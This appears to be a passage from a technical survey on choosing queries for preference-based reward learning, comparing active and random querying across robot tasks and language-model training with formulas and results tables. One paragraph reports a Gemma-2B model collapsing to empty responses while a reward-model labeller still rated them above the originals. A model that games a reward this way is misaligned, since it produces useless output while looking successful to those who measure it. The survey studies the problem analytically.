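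One test by Reddy and colleagues shows what happens when the pool lacks a needed query. An agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. During training it started near the goal, so it almost never came across the trap. In the test it started in the opposite corner. Reward models trained on the agent's own behaviour detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST could ask about any position, and its reward model detected every unsafe state. Its agent never entered the trap. The researchers designed this task to favour synthetic queries, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about other tasks.

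ReQueST was also compared with random samples from the same learned model, which separates the effect of how queries are chosen from the effect of where they come from. ReQueST needed fewer labels to classify handwritten digits, learn the navigation task and learn a car racing game. Each result comes from three runs with a simulated labeller.

Reddy and colleagues trained their model of the environment on random behaviour, which could be dangerous on a real robot. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, trained theirs on safe demonstrations by people instead. All the human data came from contractors. The agent learned to collect objects in a 3D world and behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained with standard reinforcement learning. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace and colleagues, 2024) used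 a learned model to simulate behaviour for its queries when the agent had only old recordings to learn from. The method is pessimistic about behaviour unlike the recordings, because the model is least reliable there.

### When the behaviour is impossible

If λ is too low, the search can produce behaviour that could never happen, such as a car that jumps from one part of the track to another. In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues tried only the two extremes. Ignoring realism (λ = 0) was essential there because they had deliberately made the test situations very different from those in training. For the digits, an intermediate value worked best. In the racing game, where training and test situations were similar, it was best to allow only trajectories that were possible under the learned model. The simulated labeller could answer any question from a formula, but a person may not be able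 to interpret a distorted image, so the best setting with real people would probably favour realism more.

A search can also exploit flaws in the acquisition function that would do little harm when choosing from a fixed pool. With volume removal, for example, a thorough search will end by selecting two identical clips. Ensemble disagreement may be highest for meaningless images that no camera could record.

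In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) model people's answers as unreliable when the two options are almost identical or have nothing in common. Their method, Info-Synth, then searches a continuous space for the pair with the highest mutual information, without having to score a large pool. When only a fixed set of options is available, such as existing text summaries, two variants select pairs from that set.

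Another approach creates new labelled pairs without showing them to anyone. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2024), in *SEQUEL*, encode clips with a variational autoencoder and interpolate between them. If a person prefers clip A to clip B, the method assumes that they would still prefer A after both clips have moved slightly towards each other. With feature vectors a and b, and a small fraction t, the new pair is

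a′ = a + t(b − a) and b′ = b + t(a − b)

The difference between the new vectors is (1 − 2t) times the original difference. If t is 0.1 and the reward is a weighted sum of these features, a reward gap of 1 shrinks to 0.8, and the probability that the person prefers A falls from 0.73 to 0.69. The direction of the difference vector stays the same, so a linear reward model would learn nothing new about which features matter. Any benefit must come from making a neural network's predictions smoother between the clips it has seen. Marta and colleagues report that their reward models generalised better without extra human effort. They also tested the method with people in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians.

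Interpolation can also go wrong in that setting. Suppose the robot passes a pedestrian on the left in clip A and on the right in clip B, and the person prefers A. Moving the clips towards each other brings both paths closer to the pedestrian. With a large enough t, the robot would walk into the pedestrian in both clips, and the reward model would still train on the person's preference for A.

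## Do chosen queries beat random ones in games and robot control?

Chosen queries sometimes beat random ones in games and robot control. The advantage depends on the task, and in one study chosen queries went from better than random to worse when only the algorithm that trained the policy changed. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated labellers. The few tests that compared chosen and random queries with human labellers found no clear improvement in the agent's behaviour.

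### The 2017 ablation

To measure what their selection rule contributed, Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation that replaced ensemble disagreement with random querying and left the rest of the system unchanged. They ran each version five times on simulated robots, with 700 answers per run, and three times on Atari games, with 5,500 answers per run. The simulated labeller always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

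"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" presents its results as learning curves, without a table, and reports that choosing queries by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, without naming them. Clarke says disagreement helped on some tasks, made no significant difference on others and hurt performance on the rest. According to Clarke, a 2018 follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues went back to random querying.

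Two features of the set-up probably limited how much choosing queries could help. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the answers (175 of 700) were about clips from an untrained policy, when uncertainty estimates are least reliable. On Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so by the end of a run it had dropped 2,500 of the 5,500 it had received, however informative they were.

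### Seven possible reasons for the mixed results

In a 2019 master's dissertation at Oxford, Clarke set out to explain why the rule had worked so unevenly, and listed seven ways in which active querying could fail:

1. The reward model keeps training from its old weights after each batch of answers. It has then trained on early answers far more often than on late ones, which may distort its uncertainty.
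2. The learner picks too many queries at once, so they repeat each other.
3. The acquisition function is unsuitable.
4. The method of estimating uncertainty is unsuitable.
5. The uncertainty estimates are poor in general.
6. The reward is so easy to learn that random queries are enough.
7. The agent produces informative behaviour too rarely for the candidate pool to contain much of it.

Most of the tests used CartPole, the pole-balancing task. An ensemble of five reward models estimated the uncertainty, and the learner drew ten candidate pairs for each query. After every round, Clarke trained an agent from scratch so that rewards from an outdated model could not affect the result.

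In the first experiment, active querying with any of four acquisition functions did no better than random querying. The scores were so erratic that Clarke averaged them over 40 runs, compared with five in the 2017 robot tests. A reward model trained on more answers sometimes produced a worse agent.

Retraining the reward model from scratch after each batch reduced the number of answers needed to solve the task, whether the learner chose queries at random or by mutual information. With mutual information, the learner also needed fewer answers when it picked one query at a time instead of ten, although this comparison had only six runs with single queries and 20 with batches of ten.

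With both improvements in place, Clarke compared random querying with the four acquisition functions, and also tried dropout instead of the ensemble. One control used random queries with an ensemble, to check whether averaging five reward models was enough to improve the agent. Across 20 runs of each setup, active querying still had no significant advantage.

Clarke then tested the uncertainty estimates by adding 50 copies of one pair to a pool of 50 pairs. The learner asked five queries per round. A random draw of five from this pool contains about 2.5 copies of the same pair, so it provides only three or four different questions. Random querying did much worse with the copies added, while querying by mutual information did about as well as before.

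This was a fairly easy test, because once an ensemble has fit the answer to a question, its members stop disagreeing about exact copies of it. Choosing well between new pairs is harder. The size of the estimates also looked wrong. Mutual information averaged 0.16 over the pool with copies and 0.06 over the ordinary pool, although the copies should have lowered it.

Clarke suspected that CartPole was too easy to show a difference between chosen and random queries. The agent could solve it after about 30 answers, and in an earlier study of image classification, selecting by mutual information had no significant advantage over random selection during the first 50 labels.

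### The lava gridworld

The remaining tests used a four-by-four grid in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. In the simplest version, a randomly acting agent reached the goal in 17% of clips. Active querying did not beat random querying in this version, though Clarke ran the test only once.

The harder version added a lava square, with a reward of −1, near the goal. About 95% of the random agent's clips then had a reward of zero, 4% touched the lava and 1% reached the goal. Averaged over three runs, choosing queries by mutual information or by the standard deviation of the predictions took fewer answers than choosing them at random.

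The percentages suggest why selection helped. If 95% of clips earn nothing, about 90% of random pairs compare two clips with the same reward, and the labeller can only report a tie. Let f be the share of pairs whose rewards differ. With ten candidates per query, perfect selection could raise the share of such pairs among the queries from f to

10 × f, or 100% if f is above 10%

With lava, f is about 10%, so selection could improve on random querying by up to a factor of ten. Without lava, f is about 28%, which limits the improvement to a factor of 3.5. If f were 1 in 10,000, even perfect selection would produce ties 99.9% of the time. These figures are for an agent acting randomly, and f changes as the agent learns.

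Variation ratios did significantly worse than the standard deviation, which surprised Clarke. This may be because variation ratios, like entropy, favor near-ties, and most of this pool consisted of ties. Picking ten queries at once again made mutual information less efficient. Random querying also seemed to do worse with an ensemble than with one reward model, for no obvious reason. With three runs, that may be chance, so the other differences in this experiment need some caution too.

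Clarke concluded that active querying should help when two conditions hold. Learning the reward must take more than a few answers, because uncertainty estimates are poor at first, and the agent must produce informative clips often enough for some to enter the pool. In the racing game Enduro, for example, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so a labeller who judges only by the game's score has little to compare, however the learner chooses queries. Clarke drew these conditions from two small environments and was unsure whether they would hold in more complicated ones.

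### Labellers who err, skip or judge by the ending

A labeller who is always right makes for a clean experiment but a poor model of a person. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues therefore simulated several kinds of imperfect labeller. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with each clip's total score replaced by β × S. The sum S is

S = Σ γ^(H − t) × r(t)

where r(t) is the true reward at step t and H is the number of steps in the clip. A large β makes the labeller reliable, and a γ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip. A perfect labeller has an infinitely large β and a γ of 1. Each of the others departs from this in one way:

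| Labeller | Difference from a perfect labeller |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | β is 1, so chance often decides close comparisons |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of answers |
| Skipping | Discards a pair if neither clip earns a tenth of the current policy's average for a clip of that length |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the two rewards differ by less than that amount |
| Short-sighted | γ is 0.9, so the last 10 of 50 steps carry 65% of the weight |

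Wrong answers hurt performance the most. PEBBLE and PrefPPO, which both chose queries by disagreement in this test, often performed poorly with the stochastic and mistaken labellers. Softening the training labels to allow for some errors barely helped. But on four-legged walking, the skipping and equal labellers led to better results than the perfect one did.

Lee and colleagues then compared six ways of choosing queries on four-legged walking, with ten runs each. Four were random querying, ensemble disagreement, entropy, and coverage, which spreads queries out by greedy k-centre selection. The other two shortlisted pairs by disagreement or entropy and then applied coverage. Disagreement and entropy on their own did best. Coverage was no better than random querying and took longer to compute. Lee and colleagues reported this ranking overall and did not identify any labeller for whom it was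 reversed.

Occasional mistakes don't necessarily change which queries are best. A 10% error rate reduces the value of all queries, because it limits each answer to at most 0.53 bit of information, whether the comparison is easy or hard. The stochastic labeller is a greater problem for choosing queries by entropy, because it makes most of its errors on the near-ties that this method favours.

The benchmark tested selection rules only on four-legged walking, a task where uncertainty scores had helped in the earlier PEBBLE experiments. They had not helped there on two-legged walking or cheetah running. The benchmark's coverage rule measured distances between raw states, whereas VARIQuery uses learned features. With 58 numbers per state, as in the PEBBLE experiments, a pair of 50-step clips contains 5,800 numbers, many of which may have little to do with how well the robot walks. The poor result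 for coverage is therefore weak evidence against spreading queries over a better feature space.

### Choosing from recorded behaviour

Shin and colleagues compared selection rules on fixed archives of behaviour, so the choice of queries could not change the pool they were drawn from. They first checked whether the reward mattered in each archive by training policies with every reward set to zero or to the same constant. In many archives, these policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, because they largely copied the recorded actions. Such archives can't be used to test which queries teach the reward best.

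The table adds random querying to the earlier comparison of disagreement and mutual information on five tasks. As before, a score of 100 equals the performance from training on the true reward, and 0 equals that of a random policy. The column for an uninformative reward gives the better of the scores from a zero reward and a constant reward, converted to the same scale.

| Task | Uninformative reward | Random querying | Disagreement | Mutual information |
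|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Medium maze | −11 | 72 | 86 | 71 |
| Cheetah, running | 80 | 96 | 114 | 101 |
| Merging traffic | −73 | 110 | 89 | 92 |
| Kitchen tasks | 75 | 80 | 105 | 159 |

Choosing queries by disagreement did better than choosing them at random on four of the five tasks and worse on merging traffic, although Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that it did better on all five. Two of those four were the cheetah and kitchen tasks, where an uninformative reward already scored 75 or more.

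With only three runs per score, chance can produce large gaps. In an archive of expert cheetah runs, which is not in the table, choosing queries by disagreement scored 176 and choosing them at random scored 104. Better knowledge of the reward is unlikely to explain that difference, because a constant reward worked slightly better than the true one in this archive.

The ranking also depended on how the policy learned from the reward. The scores in the table come from advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to high rewards. Shin and colleagues repeated some tests with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and lowers its estimates for actions missing from the archive. Random querying then beat disagreement in both mazes, 87 to 55 in the small one and 41 to 33 in the medium one, but mutual information beat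 both, with scores of 100 and 115.

Chosen queries produced more accurate reward models. After ten rounds of queries in the medium maze, the reward model ranked 78% of test pairs correctly when queries were chosen by disagreement and 69% when they were random. In merging traffic, the figures were 88% and 84%, yet the policy trained with disagreement did worse than the one trained with random queries. When dropout replaced the ensemble in the medium maze, the reward model trained with disagreement reached 80% accuracy, but the policy scored only 53, compared with 72 for random querying. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' warning that a more accurate reward model can be worse for training a policy.

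On the cheetah task, the advantage of choosing queries by disagreement also depended on how many random queries came first. Shin and colleagues normally started with 50 and then chose ten per round, and the advantage was smaller when they started with 25 or 100. They think 25 answers are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward without active querying. This fits Clarke's suspicion that selection helps little when the reward can be learned from few answers.

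### ROVED

Recent methods combine query selection with sources of labels that require less human effort. This can greatly reduce the number of human labels needed, but makes it harder to tell how much of the reduction comes from selection. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces ROVED, which gets most of its labels from a vision-language embedding, a pair of pretrained networks that turn images and text into vectors in the same space. A camera image gets a high score if it closely matches an instruction such as "open the door".

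1. The embedding scores every image in two clips and labels the clip with the higher total as better.
2. The reward model predicts the same comparison. The mismatch between the two is −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the embedding's label.
3. If the mismatch is small, ROVED accepts the label. If P is below 0.001, it assumes that the embedding is wrong and reverses the label.
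4. Pairs in between count as uncertain, and ROVED sends some of them to the labeller.
5. The labeller's answers train the reward model and two small networks added to the embedding.

The limit for accepting a label in step 3 is

limit = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + β × s

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels ROVED accepted in the latest update, s is the standard deviation of the mismatches, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. If ρ and s are both 0.5, ROVED at first accepts any label with P above 0.09, but requires P above 0.24 once β has fallen to 1. It therefore accepts the embedding's labels more readily early in training, when the reward model is still a poor check on them.

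If the reward model is confidently wrong about a pair in step 3, ROVED reverses a correct label and trains the reward model on its own error without asking a human.

Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. It matched PEBBLE with half as many answers on most tasks and with 80% fewer on the drawer-opening task. But ROVED also gets extra labels from an embedding, which PEBBLE doesn't have, so these savings don't measure the benefit of choosing queries.

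A version of ROVED that sent random pairs to the labeller is a fairer control. It could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of answers, but it did worse than the full method. However, it also lacked the filter for unreliable labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing queries either.

The added networks also learn without labels, by predicting which action led from one camera image to the next. When Ghosh and colleagues removed this prediction training, the success rate rose at first and later fell. They think the embedding had learned from clips of a poor policy and could not judge the improved one. Reusing an embedding that ROVED had adapted to one task also reduced the number of answers needed on a related task, in the best case to 2,500, compared with PEBBLE's 25,000. This 90% reduction partly reflects what the embedding had learned from the earlier task's labels.

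ROVED also worked with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older vision-language model, as the labeller. ROVED needed half as many answers from Gemini as a method that asked Gemini about every pair. Each answer took about five seconds, compared with less than 0.009 seconds for the embedding. Ghosh and colleagues report no tests with people.

### Labellers who contradict each other

Projects often pool answers from several people, who may disagree. In *The Human Factor*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft, Páez Franco (2024) simulated this disagreement by reversing between 0 and 100% of the answers at random. The experiments compared choosing queries at random with choosing queries by ensemble disagreement on three tasks, with three runs each.

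When no answers were reversed, choosing queries by disagreement did better than choosing them at random on two of the tasks. It scored about −11,500 on swinging up a pendulum, against −14,550 for random querying, and −989 on landing a spacecraft, against −2,210. Reversing a quarter of the answers significantly hurt random querying on both tasks, but it significantly hurt disagreement only on the landing task. The significance tests understate the uncertainty because they compared evaluations from the last part of training, which came from the same few agents.

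With more reversals, the score on the landing task fell to about −18,000 with random querying and about −30,000 with disagreement-based querying. Páez Franco takes this to mean that random querying is more resilient to conflict. But when every answer is reversed, the labels describe the opposite goal. A learner that makes better use of them will land the spacecraft worse, so a low score in that case doesn't show that the querying method handles conflict badly.

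Randomly reversed answers also differ from real disagreement between labellers. Suppose 60% of labellers consistently prefer a fast walk and 40% a smooth one. A reward model that doesn't know who answered can only predict a probability of about 0.6 that the fast clip is preferred, and further answers won't change that. As with near-ties, an entropy rule would keep selecting such pairs, while a rule based on ensemble disagreement would switch to others. Under both rules, the learned reward would favour the majority's preference.

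Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how reliable each labeller is. Their labellers judge single actions as right or wrong instead of comparing clips, and the agent also receives the true reward. If a labeller is correct with probability C, one verdict of "right" multiplies the weight of an action by

C / (1 − C)

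The factor is 9 for a labeller who is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time. For one who is right 30% of the time, it is 0.43, so that labeller's approval counts against an action.

Erskine and colleagues simulated four labellers who were right 90, 80, 60 and 30% of the time. After each episode, the agent asked them either about the actions whose quality was most uncertain or about random actions. In small grid games, with 50 runs each, the benefit of choosing queries depended on the layout. On an open map of a frozen lake, where many routes led to the goal, the area under the learning curve was 35 for chosen queries and 33 for random ones. On the most restrictive map, where every route passed through narrow gates, the areas were 26 and 19. In a taxi game, there was almost no difference.

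The experiments also included agents trained to control blood sugar in three virtual patients with diabetes, with five runs each. For the simulated adolescent, blood sugar stayed in the target range 46% of the time without feedback, 70% with random queries and 76% with chosen ones. The other two patients showed the same pattern. Choosing queries helped, but most of the improvement came from having feedback at all. The experiments did not vary the labellers' reliability while comparing chosen with random queries, so they don't show how labelling errors affect the advantage of chosen queries.

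### Tests with real people

Few experiments with human labellers include a control with randomly chosen queries. Christiano and colleagues used people to teach robots and Atari agents, but they ran each task once and always chose queries by disagreement. Feng and colleagues' human test of DUO had no random control either.

In the 2017 experiments, human answers on the robot tasks were in most cases between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient. On most Atari games, human answers often did about as well as a set of simulated answers 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was partly due to labelling errors and partly because contractors worked at uneven rates, so many of their answers concerned a narrow range of behaviour. Uneven rates could also reduce the advantage of a selection rule that works well with a simulated labeller, which answers at once.

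Shin and colleagues did include random querying in a small study with six people, who taught an agent to reach a goal in the medium maze. Retraining the ensemble between questions would have kept people waiting, so each person first answered 100 random queries. The learner then used 15 of those answers, chosen either at random or by an acquisition function. Selecting at random gave a higher score than selecting by disagreement for four people, a lower score for one and nearly the same score for the sixth. Random selection averaged about 120 and disagreement about 118, compared with 135 for training on the true reward.

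When Shin and colleagues pooled all 600 answers, making the pool six times larger, disagreement only drew level with random selection, scoring 122.6 against 122.5. Mutual information scored 104. The smaller pool may have limited the benefit of choosing, as they suggest. The other human tests with a random control also found no clear gain in behaviour or accuracy. Zhou and Biyik saw no benefit with crowdworkers' answers, and Hirota and colleagues' participants did not rate the robot's movements significantly higher when queries were chosen.

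Most of these studies, whether they used people or simulated labellers, had too few runs to detect a modest benefit. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on four-legged walking, the standard deviation between runs was about 300 points. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 16 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 300 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gain of 100 points with the same reliability takes about 140 runs per method. B-Pref used ten runs, and most of the other robot studies used three or five.

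Each new agent produces different clips, so testing with people would require new labels for every run. At 700 answers per run and four seconds per answer, 140 runs would take about 109 hours of labelling for each method. A fixed archive reduces this work because people can label one large set of pairs and researchers can reuse the answers in every run and for every selection rule.

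## Do chosen queries beat random ones for language models?

Results for language models are as mixed as those for robots. In 2026, one system that chose its queries by ensemble disagreement matched ordinary training with a tenth of the labels, though only part of that reduction came from how it chose queries. In another study, a different selection rule did no better than random querying in most comparisons.

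### What there is to choose

A robot has to act for a while to produce a new clip, but a language model can quickly write many responses to the same prompt. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and thirty make 435. The learner can choose which prompts to ask about, which pair of responses to show for each prompt, or both. It can also choose which annotator to ask. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models that assign each annotator a reliability, so that the hardest comparisons can go to the most reliable people.

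Pretraining gives a language model a strong representation before any labeling, so it doesn't need a separate representation-learning stage like REED's. That representation also helps random querying, so active querying may save fewer labels.

Many developers skip the reward model altogether. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the answers themselves, and treats the change in its own probabilities as a reward:

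r(y) = β × ln [π(y) / π0(y)]

π(y) is the probability the current policy gives response y, π0(y) is its probability under the starting model, and β is a setting. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made response A 20 times as probable as at the start and response B half as probable. The reward gap is 0.1 × ln 40, or 0.37, so the model predicts a 59% chance that the labeller prefers A. In online DPO, the current policy generates the responses, and labels are collected during training.

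### Efficient Exploration at Scale

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, maths and other topics. The labeller was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses and chose between them at random using the Bradley-Terry probability, so it sometimes picked the one with the lower score.

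The system asks one question per prompt, in batches of 64:

1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt. It draws each token (a word or part of a word) from the five most probable ones, which keeps the responses varied.
2. Each of the 100 heads with random priors predicts the labeller's preference for all 120 pairs.
3. The labeller sees the pair whose 100 predictions have the highest variance.
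4. The answers update the reward model, which then updates the policy.

Asghari and colleagues measured the win rate on 1,000 new prompts, defined as the average probability that the labeller prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. Their system used fewer than 20,000 answers to match the win rate of offline training on 200,000. They write that earlier work on active exploration reported gains of two to five times on a much narrower range of prompts.

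The choice of pair can determine whether a person compares two different answers or two wordings of the same answer. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." If twelve of the sixteen responses said positive and four said neutral, a random pair would include both answers only 40% of the time.

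Asghari and colleagues picked these examples before the reward model had trained on any answers. Its heads were still random networks, and their predictions diverged most on responses whose pretrained feature vectors differed. The first queries therefore depend mainly on the representation.

### How much came from choosing the pairs

The experiment compared four versions of the training process:

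| Version | Who writes the responses | Pair the labeller sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Random |
| Periodic | A policy retrained every 25,600 answers | Random |
| Online | The current policy | Random pair from sixteen responses |
| Online with uncertainty | The current policy | Highest-variance pair from sixteen responses |

The tenfold saving is the uncertainty version's advantage over the offline version, and the two differ in much more than which pairs are sent for comparison. Both online versions collect comparisons of the current policy's responses and update the two models after every batch. They also train the policy on the responses that the reward model ranks highest and lowest among the sixteen, while the offline version trains it on random pairs.

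The online versions also include a small fix that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. For a pair A and B, the training signal for A is

signal = P(A over B) − ½ + ε

where ε is a small positive number. Without it, a predicted preference of 0.73 for A gives signals of 0.23 for A and −0.23 for B. If ε were 0.05, they would be 0.28 and −0.18. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse, and the nudge prevented this.

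The fair test of active querying compares the two online versions, one choosing pairs by uncertainty and the other at random. Their reward models differ slightly in that the uncertainty version has a larger output network, but Asghari and colleagues found that this network did not help the other versions. The uncertainty version learned faster than the random one, and they credit both online training and uncertainty with enormous gains. They plot both learning curves but don't state how many labels choosing pairs by uncertainty saved. The chosen pairs are also used to update the policy, so some of the benefit may come from training on more contrasting responses.

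The paper also mentions a thousandfold saving, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curves for the offline and uncertainty versions with

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

where n is the number of answers and a and b are fitted to each curve. They then extended the curves and predicted that a million answers would do as much for their system as a billion for offline training. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts with one answer each, so the offline curve had to stretch 5,000 times beyond the data.

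Small errors in the slope change the estimate a lot over that distance. Under this formula, the number of offline answers needed to match n answers in the new system grows as a power of n. Going from 200,000 offline answers at n = 20,000 to a billion at n = 1 million requires a power of about 2.2. With a power of 1.8, the saving at a million answers would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

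### A null result with online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an active rule for online DPO by training four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on three datasets of 10,000 examples. The datasets covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labeller was either one of three reward models of varying quality or one of three sizes of GPT-5. Each setting had three runs.

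The active rule has two steps:

1. Write several responses to each prompt, average −ln π(y) over them, and keep the prompts with the highest averages. This estimates the entropy of the policy.
2. From these prompts, choose the pairs with the largest gap between the two DPO rewards, |r(A) − r(B)|.

Neither step measures epistemic uncertainty about the labeller's preferences. A request for a poem has high entropy because many different poems would satisfy it, even if the model can already predict which kind the labeller likes. The rule may also favour prompts with long answers, because −ln π(y) adds up over the tokens of a response.

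The reward gap is no better as a measure of what the model has yet to learn. At the start of training, π and π0 are the same, so every gap is zero and the choice is arbitrary. Later, the rule picks the pairs that the policy already ranks most confidently. If the labeller agrees with the policy, DPO learns little from the answer, because the size of its update is proportional to the probability the policy gave to the opposite answer. That probability is 0.5 for a gap of 0 and 0.12 for a gap of 2. *CoAct* (2026), which uses rules from the same 2024 paper as baselines, describes this step as choosing the pairs whose order is least certain. That is the opposite rule, so a failure of one version is little evidence about the other.

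Oh and colleagues tested 27 combinations of model, labeller and dataset, and random querying had a higher average win rate than active querying in 17 of them. They describe the difference as negligible overall, but active querying was clearly worse in some settings. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, harmlessness prompts and GPT-5 mini as the labeller, the win rate was 85% for random querying and 66% for active querying. With the 7-billion-parameter model and the three sizes of GPT-5 as labellers, random querying reached 53 to 58%, while active querying stayed between 49 and 52%, close to the 50% that would mean no improvement on the starting model.

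### Less collapse in a fragile model

Active querying did better on a different measure, average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which Oh and colleagues tracked to see whether preference training had damaged each model's general abilities. On the harmlessness task with random queries, Gemma-2B's accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points with one reward model as the labeller and 12.4 with another. With active querying, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. The random runs had standard deviations of about 15 points, so a few of them must have collapsed while others were fine.

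In one collapse, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. The win rate was still above 70%, because the reward model that served as the labeller scored an empty response higher than the original one. A win rate based on the labeller's scores can't detect this kind of failure.

Active querying did not reliably stabilise fragile models, although Oh and colleagues suggest that it might reduce their variance. On general instructions with a weak labeller, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 9.4 points on average with active querying and gained 1.1 with random querying. With a stronger labeller on the same dataset, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under either method. With only three runs per setting, one collapsed run can change which method looks safer.

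### AERO

AERO, by Singhal and colleagues, sends the prompts with the most divided ensemble votes to the labeller and uses the ensemble to label the rest. For each prompt sent to the labeller, AERO picks one of its 20 reward heads at random and takes the response that head scores highest. It pairs this with the response for which the heads' estimates of the reward gap between the two vary most. The ensemble trains only on the labeller's answers, so errors in its own labels affect the policy but not the ensemble. In an audit, the labeller agreed with 76.4% of the ensemble's labels.

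Singhal and colleagues tested AERO on three models, with a reward model as the labeller. The table compares AERO with online DPO, which queries a random pair of responses for every prompt, and with SEA, an earlier method that uses an ensemble to choose pairs but spreads its queries evenly over the prompts. The scores are length-corrected win rates against fixed reference responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

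| Model | Score before training | Online DPO: labels | Score | SEA: labels | Score | AERO: labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 8.1 | 64,000 | 8.8 | 45,300 | 11.5 | 27,300 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 10.1 | 64,000 | 12.9 | 45,300 | 14.2 | 31,500 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 29.7 | 38,400 | 40.5 | 27,300 | 44.4 | 18,300 | 44.4 |

AERO scored higher than online DPO on all three models with less than half the labels. But AERO also had a reward ensemble and thousands of synthetic labels, which online DPO lacked, so the difference in label counts doesn't measure the benefit of choosing queries.

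A better control kept the rest of the system but sent prompts to the labeller at random, at AERO's average rate. On the smallest model, choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every label budget that both versions reached. It also gave a larger area under the learning curve in all three pairs of runs, which would happen by chance one time in eight if the two methods were equally good. The control still chose which pairs to compare by disagreement, so the result applies only to the choice of prompts.

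Another experiment suggests that many of the labels were unnecessary, regardless of how the learner chose them. Singhal and colleagues sent a fixed share of prompts to the labeller, still choosing those with the most disagreement. The run with a 15% share used 10,400 labels and reached a win rate of 66.2%, while the run with a 65% share used 39,800 and reached 66.8%. AERO's own automatic threshold used about 27,000 labels and reached about 64%. Each fixed share had only one run, so the ranking means little, but nearly four times as many labels gave at most a small improvement.

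The gains were also less clear on an independent test. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.0 before training, 17.2 after AERO and 17.7 after online DPO, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

### When the most informative pair is a poor lesson

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing a pair of responses. Thirty open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each responded to about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen reward model estimated each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. A large language model then labelled the pair chosen for each prompt.

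The finished datasets were used to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model. A good query for one purpose could be a poor one for the other.

Suppose the ensemble estimates the rewards of three responses as 2 ± 0.3 for A, 0 ± 1 for B and −2 ± 0.3 for C. The predicted chance that the labeller prefers A to B is then between 67 and 96%, and the chance that they prefer A to C is between 97 and 99%. InfoMax, a pure uncertainty rule, chooses the pair with the widest range, so it chooses a pair that includes B. DeltaUCB, one of two new rules in the paper, chooses the pair with the largest plausible reward gap. This gap is 3.3 for A and B and 4.6 for A and C, so DeltaUCB chooses A and C, although the labeller's answer is almost certain.

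The other new rule, DRTS, draws a plausible reward for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. Double Thompson sampling, an older rule, picks the highest both times. The table also includes two rules that use no uncertainty estimate. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always pairs responses from the same two models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and treats the larger model's response as better, so it needs no labels.

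| Rule | Gap in judged quality, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Gain after DPO, in points | Gain in reward model accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| MaxMin | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

After DPO, InfoMax did worse than random querying on these prompts and on the three other prompt collections that Melikidze and colleagues tried. For the reward model, it scored higher than random on three of the four collections and lower on the other. This makes sense because DPO trains the model to write more like the preferred response in each pair, so the quality of that response matters as well as how informative the comparison is. InfoMax often chose responses from small, older models, whose quality was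 hard to predict. The preferred responses in its pairs had an average quality of only 3.7, compared with 4.5 for random pairs.

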